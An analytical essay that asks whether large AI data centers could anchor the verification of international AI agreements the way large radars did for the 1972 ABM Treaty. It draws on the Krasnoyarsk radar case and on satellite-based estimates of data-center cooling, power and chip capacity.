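# Can Large AI Data Centers Anchor the Verification of AI Agreements, as Radars Did for the ABM Treaty?

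## Why radars anchored the ABM Treaty, and what is asked of AI data centers

In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, or ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defenses against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on May 26, 1972. According to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, it entered into force that October and lasted until the United States withdrew on June 13, 2002. The treaty gave neither government a right to send inspectors. Each watched the other with its own satellites and sensors, which worked largely because a national missile defense then needed a few very large radars that took years to build and stood in the open.

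Researchers who design AI agreements face a similar problem. If two states promised to limit or report the training of the most capable AI models, each would need a way to detect cheating by the other. An obvious thing to watch is the data center, the industrial building that holds the computer chips. To judge whether data centers could do for an AI agreement what radars did for the ABM Treaty, we first need to know exactly what the radars did, which means starting with missile defense.

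### Why the two sides gave up missile defense

In the mid-1960s, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara argued that stability between the superpowers rested on "assured destruction", meaning that each side could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the other's society, so neither had a reason to strike first. A nationwide missile defense threatened this stability even if it worked badly, because the other side had to plan for the possibility that it worked well. That side could respond cheaply by adding warheads. The National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* attributes the American decision to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile largely to the Soviet defense around Moscow.

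In the 1960s, Pentagon planners sized American forces against a "greater than expected" threat, meaning a Soviet defense stronger than even the high-end intelligence estimates (Sankaran 2025, *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense*). By the end of the decade, the resulting arsenal could destroy half of the Soviet population and 80 percent of Soviet industry. The Pentagon's own standard for deterrence required the ability to destroy only a fifth of the population and half of the industry.

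The ABM Treaty's negotiators worried about breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a strategically significant violation. A state that feared its rival could suddenly deploy a missile defense would build warheads in advance, but it could wait if it was sure of several years' notice. The negotiators therefore wanted any violation to require years of observable construction.

### Interceptors and radars

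Safeguard, the American system the Nixon administration chose to deploy in 1969, shows how the parts of a missile defense worked together. As the National Academies describe it, a perimeter acquisition radar detected an incoming warhead several thousand miles from its target and predicted its path. A missile site radar then took over tracking and guided interceptor missiles to meet it. Computers had perhaps 10 to 20 minutes to tell warheads from decoys, assign interceptors and detonate their nuclear charges. The long-range interceptor, Spartan, worked outside the atmosphere. Sprint, with a range of 40 kilometers, was held back until the air had stripped away the lighter decoys.

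Both radars were large phased-array radars, which are fixed, building-sized installations that steer their beams electronically and can track many warheads at once. The interceptors could not be guided without them. Moskovchenko and Belyanskiy (1978), two Soviet military engineers whose article the CIA translated, called the radar system the main element of long-range reconnaissance against ballistic missiles, whose speed leaves a defender very little time to react. American scientists who opposed Safeguard objected to this dependence on radar. In the National Academies' summary, the weakest links were the "few soft radars on which the system completely depended" ("soft" means easy to destroy). The same dependence made a ban easier to verify.

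Interceptors were easier to hide, because a factory can make them indoors and an army can store them until it needs them. The Heritage Foundation's *While Opposing Reagan's SDI, Moscow Pushes Its Own Star Wars* raised the prospect that the Soviet Union could secretly build ABM missiles, as well as the smaller tracking radars, and keep them in warehouses until it deployed them. The Soviet Union also had more than 10,000 air-defense interceptors across its territory, and Sankaran notes that American negotiators worried it might secretly upgrade them into ABM interceptors.

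The largest radars, by contrast, had a long lead time (the time from the start of construction to working operation). Even writers convinced that Moscow was cheating agreed on this. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* calls battle-management radars "the long leadtime component of any ABM defense system". Large radars were a chokepoint, an item that the forbidden activity required and that few actors could build.

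### What the treaty banned, and how each side checked

In Article I, both parties agreed not to deploy a defense of their national territory and "not to provide a base for such a defense". The State Department (1972) told President Nixon that the second phrase would cover even radars built for other purposes if they could serve a nationwide ABM system. A side could therefore break the treaty by building radars, before it had deployed any extra missiles.

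Article III then listed the exceptions. Each side could defend its capital and one field of missile silos, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. Around the capital, ABM radars had to stand inside no more than six circles, each three kilometers across. The missile field could have at most two large phased-array radars and eighteen smaller ones. When the two leaders signed, the only two large ABM radars of this kind built or under construction at any such field were near Grand Forks, North Dakota. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site per country. According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, Moscow had no interest in defending a missile field and Congress would not pay for a site in Washington.

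The treaty could not ban all large radars, because both sides also needed them to warn of attack, track objects in space and monitor each other's missile tests. The negotiators instead restricted features that a photograph could show. Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of the national territory and facing outward, where they would do little to help defend the interior. A separate understanding barred most other phased-array radars with a "potential" (mean emitted power multiplied by antenna area) above three million watt-square meters. Each side could then judge a radar's purpose, imperfectly, from its position, direction and size, although the Soviet Union later broke the location rule near Krasnoyarsk.

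Article V of the treaty banned developing, testing or deploying ABM components at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles, which helped keep the radars fixed and few. The treaty has since ended, and Sankaran reports that by December 2023 the US Navy had 49 ships capable of missile defense. Upgrades allow such ships to guide interceptors with data from satellites and from radars elsewhere. Radars were a chokepoint in 1972 partly because of the engineering of the time and partly because of the treaty, and they stopped being one once the technology changed and the treaty ended.

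Under Article XII, each party verified compliance with its own "national technical means", monitoring tools, mainly satellites, that didn't need the other side's help. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring tools, which the State Department said ruled out, for example, interfering with a satellite in orbit. Each also promised not to impede monitoring through deliberate concealment, though this didn't require changes to current construction practices. The parties discussed ambiguous cases in a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission.

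Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined data on 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found only ten clauses against interference with national technical means and seven bans on concealment, all in treaties between two parties. They interpret the non-interference clauses as having made surveillance legal. A non-interference clause in an AI agreement among many states would have no precedent in their data.

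### How companies train frontier AI models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets. In the main phase of training, chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next word fragment with the actual one, calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of fragments. In later phases, the model attempts problems, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Inference means running a finished model for users or other programs.

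Engineers count the computing work, or compute, in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. A common rule of thumb puts the compute for the main phase at six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments. A model with 300 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion fragments, would take

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

For comparison, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts that year's most powerful systems at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP.

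How long such a run takes depends on the hardware. Computing speed is usually measured against the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 20,000 H100s perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and finish the run above in about 26 days. Half as many chips would take about 52 days. A compute threshold, the level above which an agreement forbids or monitors an activity, can therefore be either a total of FLOP for a training run or a computing speed for a site.

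In conventional training, the chips combine their adjustments to the weights after every step, often every few seconds, which requires very fast connections. Companies therefore put thousands of chips close together and wire them into one training cluster. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes such a cluster as a physical industrial installation with power, cooling and networking.

Training is only part of what happens in these buildings, however. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, training used to account for most spending on this infrastructure, but inference and continuing research now appear to account for a growing share. Training and inference can run on the same chips.

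### What an AI agreement would ask of data centers

Wasil and colleagues separate two violations that a verifier would have to catch: an unauthorized data center and an unauthorized training run. The difference matters for the radar comparison because a satellite may reveal an unauthorized building but cannot show what the chips inside a permitted one are computing. Verifying a declared site, one that its owner's state has reported under the agreement, would therefore require records or devices from inside. If a site is above the threshold but undeclared, the verifier would be in roughly the same position as an American photo analyst in 1972, looking for it in images taken from above.

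Proposals combine the two tasks. Daley works through a case in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set amount of compute in advance, and operators of large clusters must keep tamper-evident records. Such an agreement would let development continue while giving each side warning of what the other was doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, but one of its schemes depends on special verification hardware inside the buildings. The ABM Treaty required nothing so intrusive because each side could check compliance from outside, whereas data centers would have to support both outside observation and some access.

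### Five tests from the radar case

The treaty's history suggests that an item needs five properties to anchor verification. It must be necessary to the forbidden activity, visible from outside, slow to build, distinguishable from permitted items, and few in number. Strength in one property does not make up for failure in another, so a building visible to satellites is of little use to a verifier if the violator can do without it.

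The large radars were valuable for verification because even thousands of stored interceptors could not provide a national defense without them. The case for data centers is that, according to Brookings, training the most advanced models requires massive clusters of specialized chips in large facilities that need a lot of electricity and cooling.

The radars were easy to see because of their size, and the treaty's parties had promised not to conceal them. Large data centers are also visible from above. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, researchers used images of sites in Ajman and Memphis to find inconsistencies between company announcements and activity on the ground.

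Slowness matters because of the warning it gives. Warning time is the time between detecting a violation and the moment it gives the violator an advantage. If *L* is the lead time, *d* the delay before the other side notices, and *a* any further time between first operation and real advantage, then

warning time = *L* − *d* + *a*.

Suppose a radar takes five years to build and satellites find it after one. The other side then has at least four years' warning, which is useful only if it can respond in that time, for instance by adding warheads. Wasil and colleagues similarly ask that AI violations be detected before a state gains any meaningful unauthorized advantage. Data centers look promising by this standard because the largest need buildings, power and cooling as well as chips, and because the violator must still carry out the training run (the *a* in the formula) after the site opens.

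Distinguishability was the hardest property to secure even for radars, and the negotiators had to write rules on location and size to get it. Daley cites the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos, which are easy to recognize and count, with biotechnology, where one fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places frontier computing uneasily between the two. The best case for data centers is that an agreement could set a threshold for computing speed, much as the 1972 understanding set one for radars in watt-square meters, and require states to declare every site above it, whatever its purpose.

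Finally, analysts can study each suspicious object for years if there are only a few, as there were with radars. The argument that large AI data centers are also few rests on their cost. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of US GDP, and few organizations can build on that scale.

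There are four reasons to doubt this case. First, data centers are dual-use, meaning that they serve both permitted civilian purposes and restricted ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas a cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, goes further and calls it a category error to apply arms control's methods of counting and capping to a general-purpose technology. Second, low-communication training methods, in which distant groups of chips work on one model and exchange data only rarely, might remove the need for a single large site. Third, efficiency gains could allow a training run below the threshold to produce the kind of model that the threshold was meant to prevent. Fourth, a great many chips already exist and, like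 interceptors, they are small enough to store. A state that had set some aside before an agreement took effect would need only a place to run them.

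## The Krasnoyarsk radar: what satellites saw and what they could not settle

In July 1983 an American reconnaissance satellite photographed two antenna buildings under construction north of Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. They were part of a large phased-array radar about 760 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory. The inland site and the inward-facing antennas both broke the ABM Treaty's location rule for early-warning radars. The Soviet government denied any violation for six years, then admitted one in 1989. This case tested the treaty's reliance on radars more thoroughly than any other, because the two governments had to get from the first photograph to an agreement to tear the radar down.

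### How late the satellites were, and how much warning remained

Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) reports that the Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan to modernize its early-warning network. American analysts had to work out from photographs when construction began. In the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), they compared the unfinished buildings with similar radars near Pechora, in northern Russia, and at Sary Shagan, a missile-defense test range in Kazakhstan. They estimated that work had been under way for two to two and a half years, which puts its start in the first half of 1981.

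The estimate is rough. The transmitter building looked like Pechora's after about two and a half years of work, but the receiver building looked like Pechora's after only 15 to 21 months, so the builders had either started the receiver later or worked on it more slowly. Pechora's own start date is also uncertain. The CIA's *New Phased-Array Radar at Pechora* puts it in 1974, whereas Podvig, using Russian accounts, gives September 1975. If the later date is right, the Krasnoyarsk radar may have been up to a year younger than the analysts thought. Even then, the satellites had missed a very large building site for at least a year.

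American satellites could make out objects four inches across in good conditions, but cloud and the long Arctic night were partly to blame for the radar's late discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*. Cloud still hid the receiver building when analysts got their first image of the transmitter. Where the satellites were looking probably mattered too. At Sary Shagan, a test range that American intelligence had long watched, analysts saw the first signs of digging. Krasnoyarsk was a new site, in a region where they had no reason under the treaty to expect an early-warning radar.

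In 1985 the Los Angeles Times expected the radar to start working in 1987. Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, drew on a secret government report and gave 1988. Suppose that work began in January 1981 and would have finished in December 1987. The lead time *L* was then seven years and the detection delay *d* two and a half. With *a* again standing for any further time between first operation and real advantage,

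warning time = 7 − 2.5 + *a* = 4.5 years + *a*.

The true figure was probably higher. The Pechora radar entered service in 1984, nine or ten years after construction began. At that pace, the Krasnoyarsk radar would have started working in about 1990 or 1991, some seven years after the satellite found it. The *a* in the formula was also large, because a national defense needs more than one radar. In 1988 the Pentagon's missile defense office estimated that the Soviet Union could not complete a nationwide system with thousands of interceptors until after 2000, even if the treaty ended at once.

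### The argument over the radar's purpose

The treaty let both sides put radars for tracking objects in space wherever they liked, and the Soviet Union invoked this exemption for the Krasnoyarsk radar. In 1983 General Richard Ellis, the American representative on the Standing Consultative Commission, asked for construction to stop. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless". According to Gertz, Starodubov said the radar would track objects in space, including crewed Soviet spacecraft.

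Ellis replied that, from that site and pointing in that direction, the radar could not follow Soviet crewed spacecraft as they launched, entered orbit or landed. The radar did, however, close an obvious gap in the Soviet early-warning network, and it closely resembled other radars that Soviet officials had identified as early-warning radars.

The photographs also showed the tilt of the antennas, which was a clue to the radar's purpose because a flat antenna's tilt determines which part of the sky it covers best. The Krasnoyarsk antennas leaned back 20 degrees, like those of older Soviet early-warning radars, which could follow warheads from the horizon to about 65 degrees above it. According to the National Photographic Interpretation Center, Soviet satellite-tracking radars combined antennas at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees to cover the whole sky. The battle-management radars for Moscow's permitted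 missile defense, which tracked incoming warheads and passed them on to the radars that guided interceptors, leaned back 25 degrees. The analysts concluded that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for early warning. The tilt was good evidence against a pure satellite tracker, but weaker evidence against a battle-management radar, because the difference was only five degrees.

Many in Washington suspected that the radar was meant for battle management. Within weeks of its discovery, the Heritage Foundation, which was campaigning against new arms agreements, asserted that the radar had clear battle-management capabilities. It urged the United States to leave the treaty unless Moscow could refute the evidence. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reported that the Pentagon considered the radar a possible "long lead time element" of a nationwide defense.

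CIA analysts disagreed about how well the radar would suit missile defense. Lawrence Gershwin, a CIA official, told Congress that the radar could pass tracking data to other radars that would guide interceptors, but that this did not mean the Soviet Union intended to build a national system. Robert Gates, the agency's deputy director for intelligence, questioned the value of a defense that depended on a few vulnerable installations.

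Better evidence came in September 1987, when the Soviet government let a group from the US Congress tour the site, although the treaty did not require it to. The visitors found shoddy construction, fragile windows, a dependence on outside electricity and no protection against nuclear blast. The radar's frequency, roughly 150 megahertz, also suited it poorly to battle management. Modern battle-management radars used frequencies more than ten times higher, which allow more precise tracking and are harder for nuclear explosions to disrupt. The Krasnoyarsk radar was therefore unlikely to have been built to direct a nuclear battle.

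The Soviet Union seems to have chosen the Krasnoyarsk site to save money. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, draws on the account of two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). A site the treaty allowed, such as Norilsk in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction. After a long internal debate, Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose the cheaper inland site. Krepon calls space tracking a cover story that was "not entirely false", and Podvig agrees that the radar would certainly also have tracked objects in space.

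### Why a rule about location was easier to enforce

Satellite photographs could not establish a single purpose for the Krasnoyarsk radar, because it could track satellites, warn of attack and feed data to a missile defense. They did show where the radar stood and which way it faced, and the Soviet Union could change neither without tearing down the buildings.

As a result, people who disagreed about Soviet intentions could agree about the violation. Krepon lists several prominent supporters of arms control who said publicly that the radar broke the treaty, including Robert McNamara and Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation that negotiated it. The Heritage Foundation, which wanted to abandon the treaty, agreed. In December 1986, a Soviet official conceded in an internal note that the antenna's direction contradicted Article VI.

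The treaty's broader ban on providing "a base" for a nationwide defense was much harder to apply. The Reagan administration cited the radar, tests of air-defense equipment and several other activities as signs that the Soviet Union "may be preparing" such a defense. The Bush administration still said "may" in February 1990, four months after the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the location rule. The broader charge depended on what Soviet leaders planned to do with many separate pieces of equipment, so no single observation could prove or disprove it.

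The location rule covered early-warning radars but exempted space-tracking ones, so the two countries could still argue about a radar's purpose. *Charges of Treaty Violations* (Federation of American Scientists, 1984) could therefore still describe the dispute as one about interpreting intent. The American case depended on both the radar's location and its resemblance to its sister radars. If the negotiators had applied the rule to every radar above a certain size, whatever its use, the Soviet Union would have had no cover story, but both countries would have had to give up some useful space-tracking radars. An AI agreement that limited large data centers but exempted commercial ones would invite similar disputes about purpose.

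Russia later made a similar complaint against the United States. In The Moscow Times' *Russia Says US Radar Violates ABM Treaty*, an unnamed Russian general objected to a radar moved from a California air base to Vardø, Norway. He argued that it would help a future American missile defense, and called this "especially outrageous" after the American demands over Krasnoyarsk.

### What a watch on large radars missed

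The location rule applied only to future radars, so it did not cover the early-warning radars that the Soviet Union had by 1972 at Olenegorsk, in the far northwest, and Skrunda, in Latvia. Podvig thinks their main job was probably to alert Moscow's missile defense. Between 1973 and 1978 Soviet engineers also worked to connect the Moscow system's battle-management radars to the early-warning network. A radar could thus take on a second role after it was built, and connecting it to a new network need not involve construction that a satellite could see.

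Satellites also could not see the radars' computers and software. The radars at Pechora and at Gabala, in Azerbaijan, entered service five years late, and Podvig cites a Soviet commander who recalled serious problems with their data-processing equipment and programs. Satellites could show that the buildings at Pechora were finished but not whether the radar worked. These problems caused delay and so added to the warning time, but an analyst relying on photographs could not have counted on that, because better computers would have removed the delay without any visible change.

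Smaller radars posed a more direct threat to the treaty's logic. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began testing two that it could install much faster than the old kind. Western analysts called them Flat Twin, which came in modules, and Pawn Shop, which fitted inside a van-sized container. In 1975 Soviet crews took a Flat Twin apart at Sary Shagan and moved it to the Kamchatka peninsula, on the Pacific coast, within months. A 1978 US government report estimated that a single site using the new equipment would take about half a year to build.

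At Krasnoyarsk the satellites took two years or more to notice the construction. With the same delay, a radar that takes six months to install would already have been running for eighteen months. The formula gives

0.5 − 2 + *a* = −1.5 years + *a*,

so all of the warning would have to come from the remaining work on the defense. In this case that work was considerable. The 1978 report estimated that a nationwide system based on the new radars would still take years to build, and satellites would have had many sites to find along the way.

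The Soviet Union never deployed either radar for a national defense. American intelligence observed only three of each, all at test ranges, before Soviet crews began dismantling them in 1987. Some parts then turned up near an electronics plant at Gomel, in Belarus, and the Reagan administration called this an illegal deployment. Soviet officials invited American inspectors to look and later destroyed the parts. Small radars made verification harder even without a breakout, because a few parts were enough to start a dispute that only a visit could settle.

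Early-warning radars later became faster to build as well. In 2014, twelve years after the treaty ended, Russia was quickly finishing a newer type in the same region. *Voronezh-DM radar in Yeniseysk* (2014) followed its progress on Google Earth. By then anyone with an internet connection could find such a building, but faster construction leaves less time to respond to one.

### Six years from discovery to admission

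Construction continued for four years after the discovery. In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop if the United States gave up its early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain, but Washington refused. Mikhail Gorbachev halted the work in October 1987, a month after the congressional visit. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* dates the halt to October 1988, but a Soviet official, Viktor Karpov, had already described it to reporters in July 1988. Karpov also offered to dismantle the radar if Washington would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. He still maintained that the radar's purpose was to track "space objects".

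In September 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze agreed unconditionally to dismantle the radar, which never operated. The next month he told the Soviet parliament that this structure, the size of the Egyptian pyramids, was an "open violation" of the treaty. By February 1990 a large crane had arrived at the site, but the Bush administration reported that dismantling had not begun.

Defenders of the treaty can fairly call this a success. Satellites found the violation years before it could matter, and the United States got the radar removed without giving anything in return. The danger in the meantime was small. Kenneth Adelman, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and a critic of Soviet arms control policy, said in 1985 that American security had "not yet suffered" from Soviet violations. The Pentagon had not decided to ask for extra money for decoys or maneuvering warheads,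 the obvious way to counter a Soviet defense.

In August 1983 the Heritage Foundation complained that Washington had no answer for what to do after it detected cheating. The foundation's conclusions about Soviet war plans went far beyond its evidence, but this complaint held up well. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that in September 1988, five years after the discovery, a Pentagon-led study of "appropriate and proportionate responses" was still unfinished.

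Construction stopped four years and three months after the radar was detected. If the radar had been on course to start working at the end of 1987, diplomacy would have used up all but two or three months of the minimum warning time. The delay did little harm because the buildings were still empty shells, years from operation. A faster project would have left no such margin, which matters for data centers if they take less time to build than radars did.

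The satellites let Washington make an accusation that Moscow could not convincingly answer, but Krepon attributes the radar's removal largely to Gorbachev, who wanted a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons and accepted that the radar stood in the way. We cannot tell from this case what a Soviet leader without that incentive would have done.

One discovered violation cannot show how many others went unnoticed, but later Russian accounts provide a partial check. In January 1984 the National Photographic Interpretation Center listed six sites with finished or unfinished radars of the Krasnoyarsk type. Podvig's history, written after the Cold War with access to Russian sources, gives the same six for that date. He also says that work on a different type of large radar began in Belarus in 1982. The American list omits that radar, either because analysts had not yet found it or because they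 were counting only the one type.

The match is impressive, but it concerns buildings that the Soviet Union put up in the open and defended with a cover story about their use. A radar's owner has little choice but to build in the open, because the antenna needs a clear view of the sky, whereas AI chips can work under any roof.

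## What satellite images, cooling equipment and power supply reveal about AI data centers

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A building with tens of thousands of chips needs heavy electrical equipment and large cooling machines, most of them outdoors. Analysts can count the cooling machines in commercial satellite images and use the count to estimate the number of chips inside, usually to within a factor of two. Small sites are much harder to recognize. In one test, a computer program found every data center above 10 megawatts (MW) of power and missed all the smaller ones.

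Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, publishes a dataset of large AI data centers. Its *Methodology*, the most detailed public account of the method, explains how the group gets from the first rumor of a site to an estimate of its computing speed.

### Finding a site

The analysts usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases before they see it in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and spotted a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there because the buildings matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find some sites by chance. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

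Local permits supply details that images can't, such as how many more buildings the owner plans. Data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts, and American owners normally need an air-quality permit for them because they pollute. The application lists the generators and their capacity, and sometimes includes blueprints. Companies try to stay anonymous at this stage, and according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, Meta has operated through a holding company called Wildcat LLC. American sites still leave records that sites in a more secretive country might not, so images matter more there.

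Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten meters wide, which is enough to show when land was cleared and new buildings appeared. Analysts need sharper images to tell a data center from a factory or warehouse. They look for a combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation (the equipment that connects the site to the grid). The Federation of American Scientists notes that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. The signs vary by country. American substations are usually open lots full of steel frames and transformers, while those in China and the United Arab Emirates are often indoors.

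In the Federation's study, a trained imagery analyst doubts that people could reliably find even very large data centers in ordinary images without a tip about where to look, because the buildings may be too generic. Radars like the one near Krasnoyarsk were easier to recognize because their antenna buildings had a distinctive shape.

Governments can probably learn more from satellite images than outside researchers can. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of about 30 centimeters or finer, and American reconnaissance satellites already had finer resolution than that in the 1980s.

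### From fans to chips

Cooling equipment is the best visible clue to how much computing a building can do. Cooling towers, which evaporate water to remove heat, have a few large fans on top, while air-cooled chillers, which blow air over coils of refrigerant, have many small ones. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's cooling capacity depends closely on the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up.

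At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. They could check this against a permit, which put the towers' capacity at 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, three gallons a minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling-tower capacity, or 4,396 watts:

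144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW.

The next quantity is the IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves. It is a little lower than the cooling capacity, because the towers also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. For a company like Google, Epoch AI assumes that the whole facility draws at most 1.2 times its IT power, so the right divisor lies between 1 and 1.2. With 1.1,

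210.5 MW ÷ 1.1 ≈ 191 MW.

The last step converts power into chips. Each chip needs memory, networking and other electronics around it, and Epoch AI often multiplies the chip's own power rating by 1.74 to include them. Suppose that the building held Nvidia's B200 chips, rated at about 1,000 watts, instead of Google's own. It would then have room for

191,000,000 W ÷ (1,000 W × 1.74) ≈ 110,000 chips.

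A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so this building would have about 275,000.

Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The number of chips changes in proportion, so the building could have from 138,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents. Errors that large seem rare, since Epoch AI's own analysis suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which would narrow the range to 196,000 to 385,000. However, Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the cases it used to measure the errors, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar buildings.

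Cooling capacity also gives only an upper limit on the power the chips draw. Epoch AI's current entry for the Omaha site lists 237 MW of IT power for three buildings, an average of 79 MW each. If the buildings are alike, the towers at this one could cool more than twice the equipment that the entry assumes. The owner may have installed spare cooling in case a unit fails, or may plan to add chips later. The permit confirmed the size of the towers, but not how much of their capacity the chips would use.

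Even an exact power figure would leave the type of chip uncertain. In Epoch AI's dataset, the largest site by power is Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW and an estimated 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, has less power (946 MW) but about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, because its chips do more work per watt. The chips aren't visible from above, so analysts infer the type from estimates of what the owner has bought, and assume that chips go into service about three months after they are sold.

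Some mistakes are larger. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one such data center can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building, but for now a building without visible fans may still be an AI data center.

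### Power supply, exhaust and heat

Power equipment can be used to check the cooling estimate. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six figures for the power of each building, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The highest is 1.37 times the lowest, which is consistent with the claim that most estimates fall within a factor of 1.4.

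Substations can also help show how much power a data center can draw. A Federation of American Scientists study examined Colossus, the Memphis site that Musk's company xAI built before Colossus 2. The local utility had already marked two of the site's three substations on a satellite image and published their capacities, 8 and 150 MW. The third looked about as large as the 150 MW one, so the study inferred that it had the same capacity. The utility's announcement gave 150 MW for the third and corrected the second from 150 to 142 MW. This was a weak test, because the utility had published the answer before the study appeared and the inference needed a neighboring substation of known capacity.

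The study also reports that Epoch AI's cooling model put Colossus at roughly 200 to 500 MW. The published expected capacity of 300 MW falls within that range, but the range is wide. The comparison is also less independent than it looks, because the study's author had worked on Epoch AI's dataset.

Some sites generate their own electricity, and satellites can detect the exhaust. Colossus 2 draws power from a dedicated gas plant about 1.5 kilometers away, across the state line in Mississippi. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite instrument called TEMPO to detect and measure the plant's nitrogen oxides, which gas turbines produce as they burn fuel. This helps verification because exhaust is a sign that a turbine is running, while the turbine itself looks the same on or off. But TEMPO covers the United States and not China, its pixels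 are several kilometers wide, and a site that runs on grid power produces no such plume.

Heat is a more general sign of activity. Infrared cameras measure the temperature of surfaces, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests looking for buildings whose temperature varies little throughout the day because their chips and cooling run constantly. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched an infrared satellite that can resolve details of 3.5 meters, enough to distinguish one group of chillers from another.

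An infrared image cannot show what a data center's chips are used for. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a SatVu image of a cryptocurrency mining site where rooftop chillers and transformers stand out by their heat. SatVu says it can tell which substations and cooling systems are under load. Scher and Thiergart also think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

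### Checking an owner's claims

Companies' public announcements have provided a kind of rehearsal for checking what states declare under an agreement.

In October 2024 Khazna Data Centers announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists found that a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supported the claim. In April 2025 the company announced that the site's "steel structures" were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed that workers had not finished the foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures".

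A similar gap appeared at Colossus 2 in January 2026, when images showed only about 350 MW of cooling at a site its owner had described as a 1 GW facility, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The site has since grown to nearly 1 GW. At Vineland, a campus with one finished 50 MW building, the monitoring company SynMax looked for heat and concluded that the building was not operating months after its reported start date. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* is partly an advertisement for the company's services, but the case shows why a building's completion is poor evidence that it is operating.

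The closest parallel to a treaty violation occurred at the first Colossus site, where the company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines but photographs from a small airplane showed 35 in the spring of 2025. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The ABM Treaty's parties monitored launchers in a similar way, with each side counting them against an agreed number.

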